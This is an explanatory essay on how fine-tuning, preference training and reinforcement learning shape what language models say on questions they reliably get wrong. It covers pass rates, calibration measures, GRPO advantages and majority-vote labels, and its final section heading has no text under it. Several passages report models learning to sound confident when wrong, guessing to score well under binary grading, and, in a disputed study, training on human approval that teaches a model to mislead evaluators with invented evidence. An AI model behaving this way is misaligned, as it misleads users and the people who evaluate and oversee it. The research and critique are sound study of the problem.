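# What a model should be trained to say on questions it reliably gets wrong

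## Questions a model reliably gets wrong, and how this is measured

A language model writes an answer one fragment at a time and picks each fragment partly at random, so the same question can get different answers on different tries. To measure how reliably a model answers a question, developers ask it many times, check each answer against a known solution and count the correct ones. Current models get most ordinary questions right nearly every time, but a model gets some questions wrong on every try, and its developers then have to decide what, if anything, to train it to say.

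In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, an openly available model, how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, and told it to answer only if it knew. In ten separate trials it answered 2 or 3, but the correct answer is 1. Suppose it had also missed six more trials, for a total of sixteen misses. Sixteen attempts per question is common in training. Because the trainers know the answer, they have four options. They can train the model to spell out the word letter by letter and arrive at 1. They can train it to decline by saying it does not know. They can let it keep answering 2 but attach a probability that the answer is correct, which here should be close to zero. Or they can leave the model unchanged and add a selector, a separate rule or model that decides whether to show the user an answer.

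A question is *reliably wrong* for a model if it has a known answer and the model gets it wrong on all or nearly all of many sampled attempts. Deciding how many attempts are enough and what counts as a known answer takes some care.

### Pass rate

A model's pass rate on a question is the share of its sampled attempts that are correct. It estimates *p*, the probability that a single attempt succeeds, which nobody observes directly. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* that this estimate is coarse, since with eight attempts it can only be 0/8, 1/8, 2/8 and so on.

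If the attempts are independent, the chance that all *n* fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For *p* = 5% and sixteen attempts, that is 0.95¹⁶, or 44%.

| True chance of success per attempt | All 8 fail | All 16 fail | All 64 fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 92% | 85% | 53% |
| 5% | 66% | 44% | 4% |
| 10% | 43% | 19% | 0.1% |
| 20% | 17% | 3% | under 0.1% |

Sixteen straight failures rule out only values of *p* above about 17% at the usual 95% confidence level. Ruling out everything above 5% takes 59 straight failures. A trainer who collects all the questions that score 0/16 will therefore get some that the model can sometimes solve. For example, out of 100 questions the model can never solve and 100 it solves one time in twenty, about 144 will score zero, and about 44 of those are solvable. In a more extreme case from Chen and colleagues, a problem that the model has a 99% chance of solving at least once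 in 256 attempts still scores 0/8 about 87% of the time.

The difference between 0% and 5% accuracy matters because the model sometimes writes a correct solution to the 5% question. A trainer who samples enough answers will find one and can train the model on it. For the 0% question, the correct solution has to come from another source.

A model's pass rate also depends on how the questions are asked. Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026), in *From Small to Large*, gave twelve models medical exam questions with and without the answer choices. Mean accuracy was 82.3% with the choices and 50.9% without them, so the same models must have gotten many questions right only when they were shown the choices.

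### The same wrong answer, or a different one each time

When a question has a pass rate of zero, the model's wrong answers may vary between samples (scattered errors) or be the same each time (same-answer errors). Kalai and colleagues found scattered errors when they asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday three times and got 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong. *MENTOR* (2026), a paper on learning from failed attempts, includes an example of a same-answer error. The question is whether the real line has a nowhere dense subset (roughly, one too thin to fill any interval, even after adding its limit points) that is not a countable union of closed sets. All four sampled attempts concluded "No". The correct answer is yes, because the Cantor set is nowhere dense and has more subsets than there are countable unions of closed sets.

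Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) formally define these as "self-consistent errors" in *Too Consistent to Detect*. They compare the model's most favoured answer with fifteen answers sampled with some randomness. If all sixteen mean the same thing and are wrong, the error is self-consistent. This rule is strict, since one differing answer is enough to put the question in the other class. It makes the DEEPSEEK miscount a scattered error, even though the answers were only ever 2 or 3. *Geometric Self-Distillation for Reasoning Generalization* (2026) uses a looser threshold, defining "false consensus" as at least 75% of sixteen solutions sharing a wrong answer.

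In the *MENTOR* example, all four attempts reached the same wrong answer, "No", through different flawed arguments. Each was specious reasoning, a derivation that looks coherent but ends in a wrong answer. So matching final answers don't show that the model reasoned the same way each time.

Showing that a model repeats the same wrong answer requires looking at its answers, not just at how often it errs. *MortarBench* (2026), a test of AI agents on mortgage paperwork, poses each question with two versions of the documents. The Gemini model it tested was 10.7 times as likely to get the second version wrong after getting the first wrong as after getting it right. The paper concludes that most errors come from false beliefs and few from chance. But some questions are harder than others, and that alone would produce a high ratio, even if the model guessed afresh every time on the hard ones.

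A yes/no question has only one wrong answer, so a model that fails it repeatedly always makes the same error. The run of failures is still informative, because a model guessing at random would miss sixteen times in a row with a probability of only 1 in 65,536. With four choices, the probability is about 1%. Sixteen misses out of sixteen on a multiple-choice question are therefore decent evidence that something is pulling the model towards a wrong option.

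### Four causes

Models get some questions wrong because they lack a fact. Nothing about a person predicts their birthday, so a model that has not learned the date can only guess. Kalai and colleagues prove a lower bound on the error rate after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict a huge body of text. If 20% of birthday facts occur exactly once in that text, the model should get at least about 20% of birthday questions wrong. Its wrong answers would probably differ from one another, as the three dates did.

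Training text contains mistakes, and models repeat them. Models can also learn faulty procedures. *K2-Horizon* (2026), the report on a family of open models, describes a materials-science task on which the model converted GPa⁻¹ to TPa⁻¹ in all four trials by dividing by 1000 instead of multiplying. An absorbed misconception is the obvious candidate when a model keeps giving the same wrong answer, but Tan and colleagues mention common misconceptions and biases from later training only as possible causes, and leave the question to controlled experiments.

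**A problem may be beyond the model's ability** even when the model has every fact it needs. DeepSeek-V3 receives the word DEEPSEEK as a few multi-letter chunks, which makes its letters awkward to count. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out long reasoning before it answers, spells out the word and counts correctly. Ability therefore depends on the model and on how much it is allowed to write. When a task is far beyond a model's ability, sampling more answers does not help. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioner's account of reinforcement learning, describes a run in which the model earned a reward of exactly zero for 156 training steps.

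When the answer key is faulty, a model marked wrong may be right. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues, 2025) quotes a school problem that begins "You had 14 bags with equal number of cookies" and ends by asking how many bags of cookies there are. The key gives the answer as 2, although the problem states that there are 14.

Most question sets have few wrong answer keys, but the questions with wrong keys make up a large share of those that models always miss. Suppose 20 of 1,000 questions have wrong keys, and a model truly fails on 50 of the others. If it answers the 20 miskeyed questions correctly, they make up 20 of its 70 apparent failures, or 29%. For a better model that truly fails on only 10, they make up 20 of 30, or 67%.

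Audits suggest that many questions models reliably get wrong are themselves faulty. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a review of 138 programming tasks that the company's o3 model did not consistently solve over 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and 59.4% of the tasks had materially flawed tests or descriptions. One test required a function whose name the task description never mentioned. In Nananukul and Kejriwal's medical set, all twelve models missed the same 107 of 3,076 questions, and on 94 of those at least eight models agreed on one answer other than the key. A newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, judged 65 of the 107 keys wrong, outdated or ambiguous. No clinician checked those judgments, and the two researchers note that models that learned from overlapping text can share a mistake.

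Some reliable failures are the model's own errors, not faults in the answer key. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) found that 68.8% of the groups of attempts in which every attempt scored zero were on tasks whose tests reject correct code. Yet when the researchers switched off the faulty checks, only about a fifth of the failed attempts on such tasks passed the remaining tests. Vendrow and colleagues also found real failures among the bad labels. Most of the models they tested in January 2025 could not say what got "full of ink" when someone stirred coffee with a pen.

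The answer key therefore needs checking before any of the four policies makes sense. This matters most when trainers teach the "right" answer with reasons, because a wrong key would train the model to argue fluently for a false answer. A second check is not much use if it relies on the same method as the first. *K2-Horizon* reports that the reference solution and the checking program sometimes made the same mistake in deriving the answer. It treats a zero score as reliable only after a separate check has substituted the key's answer into the original problem and confirmed that it works.

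### How training changes an answer

After pretraining, developers shape a model's replies in three main ways. One is *supervised fine-tuning*, in which they supply a question and the reply they want, then adjust the model to make each successive fragment of that reply more likely. The replies can come from people, a stronger model or the model itself. *EPICAR* (Yeom, Sok and colleagues, 2026) describes methods that sample many solutions, keep those with a correct final answer and fine-tune the model on them.

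In *preference training*, people (or a model standing in for them) compare two replies to the same prompt and choose the one they prefer. Training then makes replies like the chosen one more likely. Some methods first train a reward model to predict these choices, then train the language model to get higher scores from it; others train the language model directly on the pairs. Nobody in this process has to know the correct answer, so a wrong reply that reads well can be chosen.

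In *reinforcement learning with checkable answers*, the model writes several attempts at a question, a program compares each final answer with the correct one, and training makes higher-scoring attempts more probable and lower-scoring ones less probable. The score is usually a binary reward, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". In the basic version, the program checks only the final answer, and the rationale, meaning the written reasoning before or with the answer, gets the same score.

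### Calibration and its three measures

A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. Yeom and colleagues measure a model's confidence by asking it whether its answer is correct and comparing the probabilities it assigns to "yes" and "no". They score these confidence estimates with three standard measures.

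*Expected calibration error* groups answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of answers. Suppose a model answers ten questions. It gives five answers with 90% confidence and gets three right, and it gives the other five with 50% confidence and gets two right. The gaps are 30 and 10 percentage points, so the error is 0.20.

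The *Brier score* is the mean squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so lower is better. A wrong answer given with 90% confidence scores 0.81, and a right one scores 0.01. The average over the same ten answers is 0.29.

*AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) depends only on how answers rank by confidence, not on the confidence levels themselves. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 means confidence is no better than chance at ranking right answers above wrong ones. The ten answers make 25 right–wrong pairs. The right answer has higher confidence in 9 of them and ties in 12, so the AUROC is (9 + 6)/25, or 0.60.

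The measures can disagree badly. Below, model A is the one just described, and B and C also get five of ten right.

| Model | Expected calibration error | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: 90% on five answers, 50% on five | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.60 |
| B: 50% on everything | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| C: 99% when right, 98% when wrong | 0.49 | 0.48 | 1.00 |

B is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help us tell which answers to trust. C is very overconfident, but a confidence cut-off at 98.5% would remove all its errors. In real models too, one measure can improve while the other gets worse. When Yeom and colleagues applied their method to the small model Qwen-3-1.7B, its AUROC rose from 0.408 to 0.637, but its calibration error also rose, from 0.101 to 0.297.

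We can learn very little about the questions a model reliably gets wrong from a good calibration score on a whole test. Suppose a model always gets seven of ten questions right and always gets the other three wrong, and it states 70% confidence on all ten. Its calibration error is zero, even though it claims 70% on three questions it has no chance of getting right. The Brier score does reflect the problem, because this model scores 0.21, while a model that states 100% on the seven and 0% on the three scores 0.

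### When answering pays

Selective prediction lets a system answer some questions and decline the rest. C. K. Chow worked out the best trade-off between errors and rejections for pattern-recognition systems in 1970, and Ran El-Yaniv and Yair Wiener developed a modern theory of selective prediction in 2010. Coverage is the share of questions the system answers, and risk is the error rate among those answers. A model that answers all of 100 questions and gets 30 wrong has 100% coverage and 30% risk. If it declines the 20 it is least sure of, and 15 of those would have been wrong, coverage falls to 80% and risk to 15 in 80, about 19%. This works only if the errors tend to be among the answers the model is least sure of, so it doesn't remove errors where the model gives the same wrong answer each time with high confidence.

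Where to draw the line depends on what a mistake costs. Let a right answer score +1, declining 0 and a wrong answer −*L*. If the chance of being right is *p*, answering earns on average

*p* × 1 − (1 − *p*) × *L*.

This beats the zero for declining when *p* > (1 − *p*)*L*, which rearranges to

*p* > *L*/(1 + *L*).

The break-even point is 1/2 when *L* = 1 and 9/10 when *L* = 9. An answer with an 80% chance of being right scores 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 on average under the first penalty and 0.8 − 1.8 = −1.0 under the second, so the model should answer in the first case and decline in the second. To make a model answer only above a chosen confidence *t*, Kalai and colleagues set the penalty for an error at *t*/(1 − *t*), which is 1 at 50%, 3 at 75% (their text mistakenly gives 2) and 9 at 90%.

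The binary reward is the case *L* = 0, where the break-even point is zero and any chance of success makes guessing score higher on average than declining. The sampling problem matters under this reward because guessing is better than declining at a 5% pass rate but scores the same at exactly 0%. With *L* = 1, a guess loses 0.9 points on average at a 5% pass rate and a full point at 0%, so declining is better in both cases and the trainer doesn't need to tell the two pass rates apart. Trainers can build in such a penalty with a ternary reward that ranks a correct answer above declining and declining above a wrong answer. However, a model can follow the break-even rule only if its estimate of *p* is roughly right.

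## What standard training teaches on these questions

When a model cannot reach the right answer to a question, supervised fine-tuning is the only usual training method that shows it that answer. It trains the model to copy the answer, and there is good evidence that this can make the model worse at other questions. Preference training teaches the model to prefer some of its wrong replies over others. Reinforcement learning with a binary reward gives every attempt a zero, which in the most common setup leaves the model unchanged.

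### Copying an answer the model does not know

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, argued in an April 2023 lecture that training a model to copy correct answers can teach it to make things up. In his example, reported by the technology news site The Decoder, a fine-tuning set includes a question about the genre of Star Wars, with the answer "Sci-Fi". The model learned that fact in pretraining, so the example only teaches it to report something it has already learned. Now suppose the set also includes a question about the name of the Han Solo spin-off film, which the pretraining text never mentioned. The answer, "Solo", is correct, but because the model never learned it, the example can teach the model to produce a plausible title when asked for one.

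Goldberg (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, described two things a model can learn from being trained on an answer that isn't in its knowledge. It can memorise that one question and answer, which does little harm but also little good, since trainers want it to handle questions outside the training set. Or it can learn the general habit of answering whether or not it has the fact. The people who write fine-tuning data can't easily avoid teaching this habit because they don't know which facts the model has. Having a stronger model write the data doesn't help. Schulman predicted that a small model trained on ChatGPT's replies would make more things up, because it has less knowledge than ChatGPT. Goldberg added that the small model may also learn to decline questions it could have answered, where ChatGPT declined them.

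Leo Gao's *Behavior cloning is miscalibrated* (2021) gives an earlier version of the argument that also explains the confident tone. People write confidently about things they have looked up. A model that imitates their text has to guess what they found, but writes just as confidently.

Trainers who have measured pass rates are better placed than Schulman's annotators, because they know roughly which answers the model lacks. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) measured pass rates and then tested the argument. They used PaLM 2-S, a Google model that had only been pretrained, and short factual questions of 12 types, such as where a place is. They asked each question with ten different sets of worked examples, taking the model's most likely answer and 16 random samples each time, for a total of 170 attempts. If none was correct,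 they classed the fact as unknown. This is a strict test, because a question with a 5% pass rate would fail 170 independent attempts only about once in 6,000. Even so, 36% of the questions were classed as unknown.

They then built fine-tuning sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts, each paired with the correct answer, and trained the model on each set for up to 50 passes. The test questions did not overlap with the training questions, so the model had to answer them from what it had learned in pretraining.

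The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. At the point of best performance, usually after five to ten passes, it had learned most of the known facts and few of the unknown ones, and removing the unknown facts from the training set made almost no difference to test accuracy. The harm came later, as the unknown facts sank in. Gekhman and colleagues found that a simple formula explained 86% of the variation in test accuracy (in per cent):

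accuracy ≈ 36.9 + 7.3 × *K* − 8.3 × *U*

Here *K* and *U* are the shares of the training set that are, respectively, known and unknown facts the model has learned. For a training set that is half known and half unknown, the formula gives an accuracy of 40.6% if the model has learned all the known facts and none of the unknown ones. If it has learned both halves, the predicted accuracy drops to 36.4%.

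A training set made up entirely of unknown facts reduced accuracy the most. Between the best stopping point and the fiftieth pass through the data, accuracy fell from 37.5% to 25.8%. On questions that PaLM 2-S had always got right with its most likely answer before fine-tuning, it fell from 95.6% to 55.8%, while on unknown test questions it rose from 0.6% to 3.2%. Accuracy also fell on seven types of question that were not in the training data, but the effect was smaller, with a coefficient of −3.0 compared with −8.3.

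These results show that repeatedly training a model on facts it doesn't know is harmful, but they are weaker evidence for Schulman's explanation. A habit of guessing would lead the model to make up answers it doesn't know, but would not by itself make it miss facts it used to get right every time, which is most of what the experiment measured. Another possible explanation is interference. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites a finding that after a model learns new facts, the names it learned as answers become more probable even in unrelated contexts. Those names could then displace answers the model already had.

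Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, tested the guessing explanation more directly by looking at which wrong answers a model gives. They hypothesized that training can't quickly fit each answer separately when the model can't work out the questions, but can still lower the average loss by teaching the model which answers tend to go with unfamiliar questions. They call the result a "blind guess", the single distribution of answers that gives the lowest average loss across all the unfamiliar training examples without using the question. If they are right, the model should fall back on the same distribution on unfamiliar questions after training.

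In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned two copies of Llama 2 7B, a small open model, on MMLU, a set of four-option exam questions. For the first copy, the target answers were spread evenly over A, B, C and D. For the second, the targets had the same even spread on familiar questions but were half B and half C on unfamiliar ones. Both models favoured the right letter on familiar test questions. As the test questions became less familiar, the first model's answers moved towards an even spread over the four letters, and the second's towards half B and half C, whatever the correct letter was.

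On TriviaQA, a set of short trivia questions, they measured unfamiliarity by sampling 12 answers and counting the wrong ones. They compared three ways of labelling the training data:

| Training labels | Behaviour on unfamiliar test questions |
|---|---|
| Correct answer for every question | More and more wrong answers |
| "I don't know" for unfamiliar questions, correct answers for the rest | More and more "I don't know" |
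| The same number of "I don't know" labels, placed at random | Declined no more often than on familiar questions |

The random labels show that it matters which questions are labelled "I don't know", not just how many. Gekhman and colleagues saw something similar when they relabelled the unknown half of a training set. With the true answers as labels, the model answered every test question and got 43% right at the best stopping point and 38.8% after 50 passes. With "I don't know" as the label, it answered 58.7% of questions and got 61.8% of those right, and that accuracy held after 50 passes. Across all test questions, the relabelled model got about 36% right and 22% wrong and declined 41%, while the model trained on true answers got 43% right and 57% wrong at its best stopping point. Relabelling therefore removed more than half of the wrong answers, but it also reduced the share of correct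 answers by about seven percentage points.

Each study used one fairly small model and short questions, and neither separated same-answer errors from scattered ones. Gekhman and colleagues' example of an unknown fact looks scattered. Asked where Benedict is, the model answered Louisiana, New Mexico, Washington and Texas, while the answer key has Hubbard County. Several American places are called Benedict, which partly explains the errors. Kang and colleagues attribute the blind guess to the lack of any useful link between question and answer. That explanation fits a birthday the model doesn't know, but not a misconception, where the model has a strong link to the wrong answer. Training on the correct answer might do less harm with misconceptions, or more, and these experiments don't show which.

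Developers have acted on the findings anyway. According to Gekhman and colleagues, Meta's developers kept the fine-tuning examples for their Llama 3 models consistent with what the models had learned in pretraining. That means leaving out many of the questions the model reliably gets wrong.

### Choosing between two wrong answers

Preference training never needs the right answer, so it can run on any question. The usual formula comes from the Bradley–Terry model of paired comparisons. A reward model gives each reply *y* to a question *x* a score *R*(*x*, *y*), and the difference between two scores sets the probability that a rater prefers one reply to the other:

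P(chosen beats rejected) = σ(*R*(*x*, chosen) − *R*(*x*, rejected)), where σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

If the scores are equal, the probability is 50%. A gap of 2.2 makes it 90%. The training loss is the negative logarithm of this probability, so training widens the gap between the scores of the reply the rater chose and the one the rater rejected.

Direct preference optimization, or DPO, skips the separate reward model. It uses the same loss but defines the score as

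*R*(*x*, *y*) = β log(π(*y* | *x*) / π₀(*y* | *x*)),

where π is the probability that the model in training gives the reply, π₀ is the probability before training began, and β is a constant. A reply's score goes up when the model becomes more likely to give it. The formula has no term for whether the reply is correct.

Take the DEEPSEEK question again. Suppose the model gives reply A half the time: a tidy sentence that says there are two Ds and points to where each one is. It gives reply B, a bare "3", 49% of the time, and the correct reply C, "1", the remaining 1%. A rater who sees A and B picks A. At the start, both scores are zero and the loss is log 2, or 0.69. In the simplest case, where the model has one adjustable number (a logit) for each reply, training raises A's number, lowers B's by the same amount and leaves C's alone. Moving each by one unit gives:

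| Reply | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| A: "2", with an explanation (wrong) | 50% | 87.7% |
| B: "3" (wrong) | 49% | 11.6% |
| C: "1" (correct) | 1% | 0.6% |

With β at 0.1, the loss has only fallen to 0.60, so further training on the pair would push A higher. Nothing in the loss pushes the model towards C, though C's share can still change. In a real network, the replies share parameters, so C can move either way. C can also rise a little if B starts out much more common than A, because some of the probability B loses goes to C.

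Preference training works as intended on a pair of replies that includes the correct one, provided the rater recognises it. Kalai and colleagues cite studies in which preference training reduced conspiracy theories and common misconceptions, where raters can often tell which reply is true. But on a question with a 1% pass rate, about 98% of randomly drawn pairs consist of two wrong replies. Schulman also complained in his lecture that a ranking doesn't show how much better or more correct one answer is, and that raters often lack the information to check a claim, so they approve "what's convincing, what sounds right".

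Reward models can also be unreliable on unfamiliar questions. Kang and colleagues trained two versions of a reward model to judge whether a reply was correct. In both versions' training data, half the familiar examples were correct, but the unfamiliar examples were all correct for one version and all wrong for the other. On unfamiliar test questions, the first version tended towards judging every reply correct and the second towards judging every reply wrong. They also found that overestimated rewards generally do more harm in later training than underestimated ones. Too high a score can train the model to give a wrong answer, while too low a score at worst trains it away from a good one.

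### Confidence and persuasion

Reward models also favour replies that state high confidence. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, took replies from a standard test of reward models and compared copies of each that differed only in an attached confidence score, either high (7 to 10) or low (0 to 3). The reward models consistently preferred the copy with the high score, even when the reply was labelled the worse of its pair in the test set. A model could therefore raise its reward on a question where every reply is wrong just by sounding surer.

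Leng and colleagues also used CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, to compare models before and after preference training. The models' stated confidence varied a good deal before training but was mostly near the top of the scale afterwards.

The effect on calibration error is less clear. The paper reports that ordinary preference training made calibration worse, but for Llama3-8B its figures show lower calibration error after training in 9 of 12 comparisons. The improvement seems to have come from better answers. With step-by-step reasoning on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, accuracy rose from 54.8% to 73.9% after training, and calibration error fell from 0.437 to 0.257. Those numbers fit an average stated confidence of about 98% before training and nearly 100% after, so the model still claimed near certainty on the questions it got wrong.

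The remedy trains the reward model to prefer high confidence on chosen replies and low confidence on rejected ones. On GSM8K, this cut calibration error by another 6.4 points and raised accuracy by 2.7 points compared with ordinary preference training. But a chosen reply is only the preferred one, and it can be wrong. In the DEEPSEEK pair, the remedy would teach the reward model to favor high confidence on the tidy wrong reply.

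A separate question is whether preference training makes wrong answers more convincing to people, and the main experiment on it is disputed. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained one small model to choose between two answers about a long passage and argue for its choice, and another to write programs. They trained the first using reward models that had been trained on human judgments. They rewarded the second for passing the two easiest tests, because their evaluators tended to write simple tests. People then had three minutes to judge each answer and ten to judge each program. Approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points after training, but correctness barely changed.

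Wen and colleagues also looked only at questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, and measured how often evaluators accepted the wrong output:

| Task and source of reward | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Passages, judgments collected for this task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Passages, general chatbot preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

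In the first of these setups, the evaluators' overall error rate rose from 42.9% to 58.5%, which is worse than chance. The trained model's arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence was more believable. Before training, it sometimes started out defending one option and ended up defending the other, which made the error easier to notice. When Wen and colleagues trained on actual correctness instead, accuracy improved and the model misled people far less often when it was wrong.

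Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, reviewed the code and concluded that much of this may be due to major bugs, which made the training setup unrealistic and easy to exploit. They fixed the problems in one experiment, reran it and found no evidence for the original claim. They still think that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead, which they call clearly true in theory and seen in practice. Until someone repeats the other experiments with the bugs fixed, the percentages in the table are not a reliable measure of the size of the effect. The loss function and the results from Leng and colleagues give stronger support for the claim that preference training can favour a better-looking error.

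### Eight attempts and a binary reward

Reinforcement learning with checkable answers has an advantage here, because a wrong answer never scores more than zero, however well it reads. The trouble is that most versions learn only from differences between attempts. In the common method known as GRPO (group relative policy optimization), the model makes a group of attempts at one question, and each attempt gets an *advantage*:

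advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group.

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative one less probable, in proportion to its size. Suppose the model makes eight attempts and one is correct. The mean reward is 1/8, or 0.125, and the standard deviation is √(0.125 × 0.875), or 0.33. The correct attempt gets (1 − 0.125)/0.33 = +2.65 and each of the seven failures gets −0.125/0.33 = −0.38. (Some software divides by the sample standard deviation, which makes these +2.47 and −0.35.)

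| Correct attempts out of 8 | Advantage of each correct attempt | Advantage of each wrong attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

When all eight attempts are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero. The standard deviation is also zero, so software adds a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero. The question therefore has no effect on the model, and training discourages neither a long, confident, mistaken derivation nor a short, tentative guess.

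A single lucky guess changes this, because it gets the largest advantage in the table. That advantage applies to everything the model wrote in that attempt, including the rationale and the tone. If the answer was right but the rationale was nonsense, training still makes that rationale more likely.

How often a lucky guess is rewarded depends on the question. A model that guesses a birthday at random from 365 dates has about a 2% chance of being right at least once in eight attempts. With four options, the chance is 90%. A same-answer error is never rewarded, even on a multiple-choice question, because the model keeps choosing the same wrong option. This kind of training therefore leaves same-answer errors mostly unchanged and rewards lucky guesses on questions where the model has no settled answer.

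### Why some pipelines drop these questions

Since all-wrong groups contribute nothing, some developers remove them. *DAPO* (2025), the report on an open reinforcement-learning system, describes a filter called dynamic sampling. The system discards every question whose attempts were all correct or all wrong, and draws more questions until the batch is full. Without the filter, groups with zero advantage take up places in the batch, which makes each update smaller and noisier. *DAPO* reports that training with the filter reached the same performance faster, even though the system had to generate more attempts.

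The filter doesn't remove any learning signal, because the groups it discards had none, but it does affect where the training effort goes. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) argues that because *DAPO* gives every question the same number of attempts, it nearly always discards hard questions and concentrates training on those of medium difficulty. *Reinforce-Ada* instead gives harder questions more attempts. For a question with a 1% pass rate, 8% of groups contain a correct solution to learn from when each group has 8 attempts, compared with 47% when each has 64.

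If the pass rate is truly zero, trainers have to supply a solution, for example through rationalization, in which they show the model the answer and it writes reasons for it. If they don't, the model will still give the same wrong answer after training, unless training on other questions changes it.

### When the majority answer is the label

Some pipelines use the model's most common answer in place of an answer key. *TTRL* (test-time reinforcement learning, 2025) samples 64 answers to a question, treats the most common one as correct and rewards the attempts that match it. The paper reports gains on standard benchmarks, which makes sense where the most common answer is usually right. On questions the model reliably gets wrong, this method would reward wrong answers, because the most common answer is wrong almost by definition.

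What happens next depends on whether the model keeps giving the same wrong answer. Suppose it answers the DEEPSEEK question 64 times and says "2" 50 times, "3" ten times and "1" four times. It also answers a birthday question 64 times, always wrongly, and its most common date comes up only three times. If all 64 attempts at each question form one group, the advantages are as follows.

| | DEEPSEEK: 50 of 64 agree | Birthday: 3 of 64 agree |
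|---|---|---|
| Rewards that match the true answer key | 10 of 64 (16%) | 61 of 64 (95%) |
| Advantage of the majority answer | +0.53 | +4.51 |
| Advantage of every other answer | −1.89 | −0.22 |

In the DEEPSEEK case, the four correct attempts get an advantage of −1.89, the same as the attempts that said "3", so training pushes the model away from the right answer on the few occasions when it finds it. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the resulting cycle: training rewards a popular wrong answer, which makes that answer more common and increases its lead in the next vote. The frequent error becomes a same-answer error once all 64 attempts agree, and the process then stops because every advantage is zero.

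In the birthday case, most of the rewards are accurate even though the label is wrong, because a wrong answer that differs from the wrong label still correctly gets zero. *TRUER* (2026) describes this as a "lucky hit" effect. But the three attempts that matched the label get an advantage of +4.51, so the strongest push in the group is still towards an arbitrary wrong date.

Taking more samples helps with only some of these mistakes. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes questions on which the model's most probable answer is wrong from those on which the sample happened to produce an unrepresentative majority. A larger sample fixes the second kind, but on the first it makes the vote more certain to land on the wrong answer. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) rewards an answer only when agreement is strong. This would protect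 the birthday question but would not help with a same-answer error, which passes any test of agreement. *TRUER* trains a separate corrector on questions with known answers, emphasizing wrong majorities and correct minorities. This works around the problem by reintroducing an answer key, though only for other questions.

### Grading that gives nothing for declining

Kalai and colleagues argue that models keep guessing because of how tests are scored. They prove that under binary grading, which gives no credit for declining, declining is never the best response, whatever the test-taker believes about the correct answer. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined grade this way. The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale on which declining may still score below a fair answer that contains made-up facts.

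Leaderboards that count only correct answers can favor models that guess. Suppose model A knows the answers to 70 of 100 questions and declines the other 30, while model B is identical except that it guesses on those 30 and gets three right. B scores 73 and A scores 70, so a developer choosing by score would pick B, even though it gave 27 wrong answers and A gave none.

Kang and colleagues had in effect already tested this with reinforcement learning. Their models could answer or decline, and scored +2 for a correct answer and −3 for a wrong one. Declining scored −3 in one version and 0 in the other. A random guess among four options scores 0.25 × 2 − 0.75 × 3 = −1.75 on average, so guessing is better than declining in the first version and worse in the second. As the questions became less familiar, models trained on the first version guessed more and models trained on the second declined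 more, as expected.

Kalai and colleagues propose that mainstream benchmarks state a confidence target, and the penalty that goes with it, in their instructions. Some exams, including India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT, have long deducted marks for wrong answers, but the stated target and the use in mainstream benchmarks are new. Kalai and colleagues argue that one model can adapt to any stated penalty, whereas if the penalty is hidden, cautious and bold models will each do well under different penalties and nobody can say which is better.

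They also anticipate the objection that search tools will supply the missing facts. They respond that binary grading still rewards a guess whenever the search fails, and that search may not help with errors such as miscounting letters. Another likely objection is that the field just needs better tests for made-up answers. They respond that a few such tests would have little influence while the main benchmarks go on rewarding guesses.

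The argument describes the best strategy under a scoring rule, but training doesn't always find that strategy. On a question with a pass rate of zero, binary reinforcement learning doesn't push the model towards either guessing or declining. The push towards guessing has to carry over from other questions, where guesses are sometimes rewarded. Changing the reward may not be enough to reverse it. Goldberg pointed out that if a model never says "I don't know", training can't reward it for doing so. He suggested supervised fine-tuning on some examples of declining before reinforcement learning begins.

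Binary grading doesn't explain the confident tone, because it gives "Probably 2, but I'm not sure" and "Definitely 2" the same mark. Imitation and biased reward models are better candidates. Grading also can't be the only cause of made-up answers, since Kang and colleagues produced them with supervised fine-tuning alone, which involved no test score.

A confidence target also does little to prevent same-answer errors that the model makes with high confidence. With the target at 75%, a wrong answer loses three points. If the model assigns a 95% probability to its wrong answer, the expected score for giving it is, by that estimate, 0.95 − 0.05 × 3 = 0.8 points, so the model answers and loses three points every time.

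## The case for teaching the right answer with its reasoning

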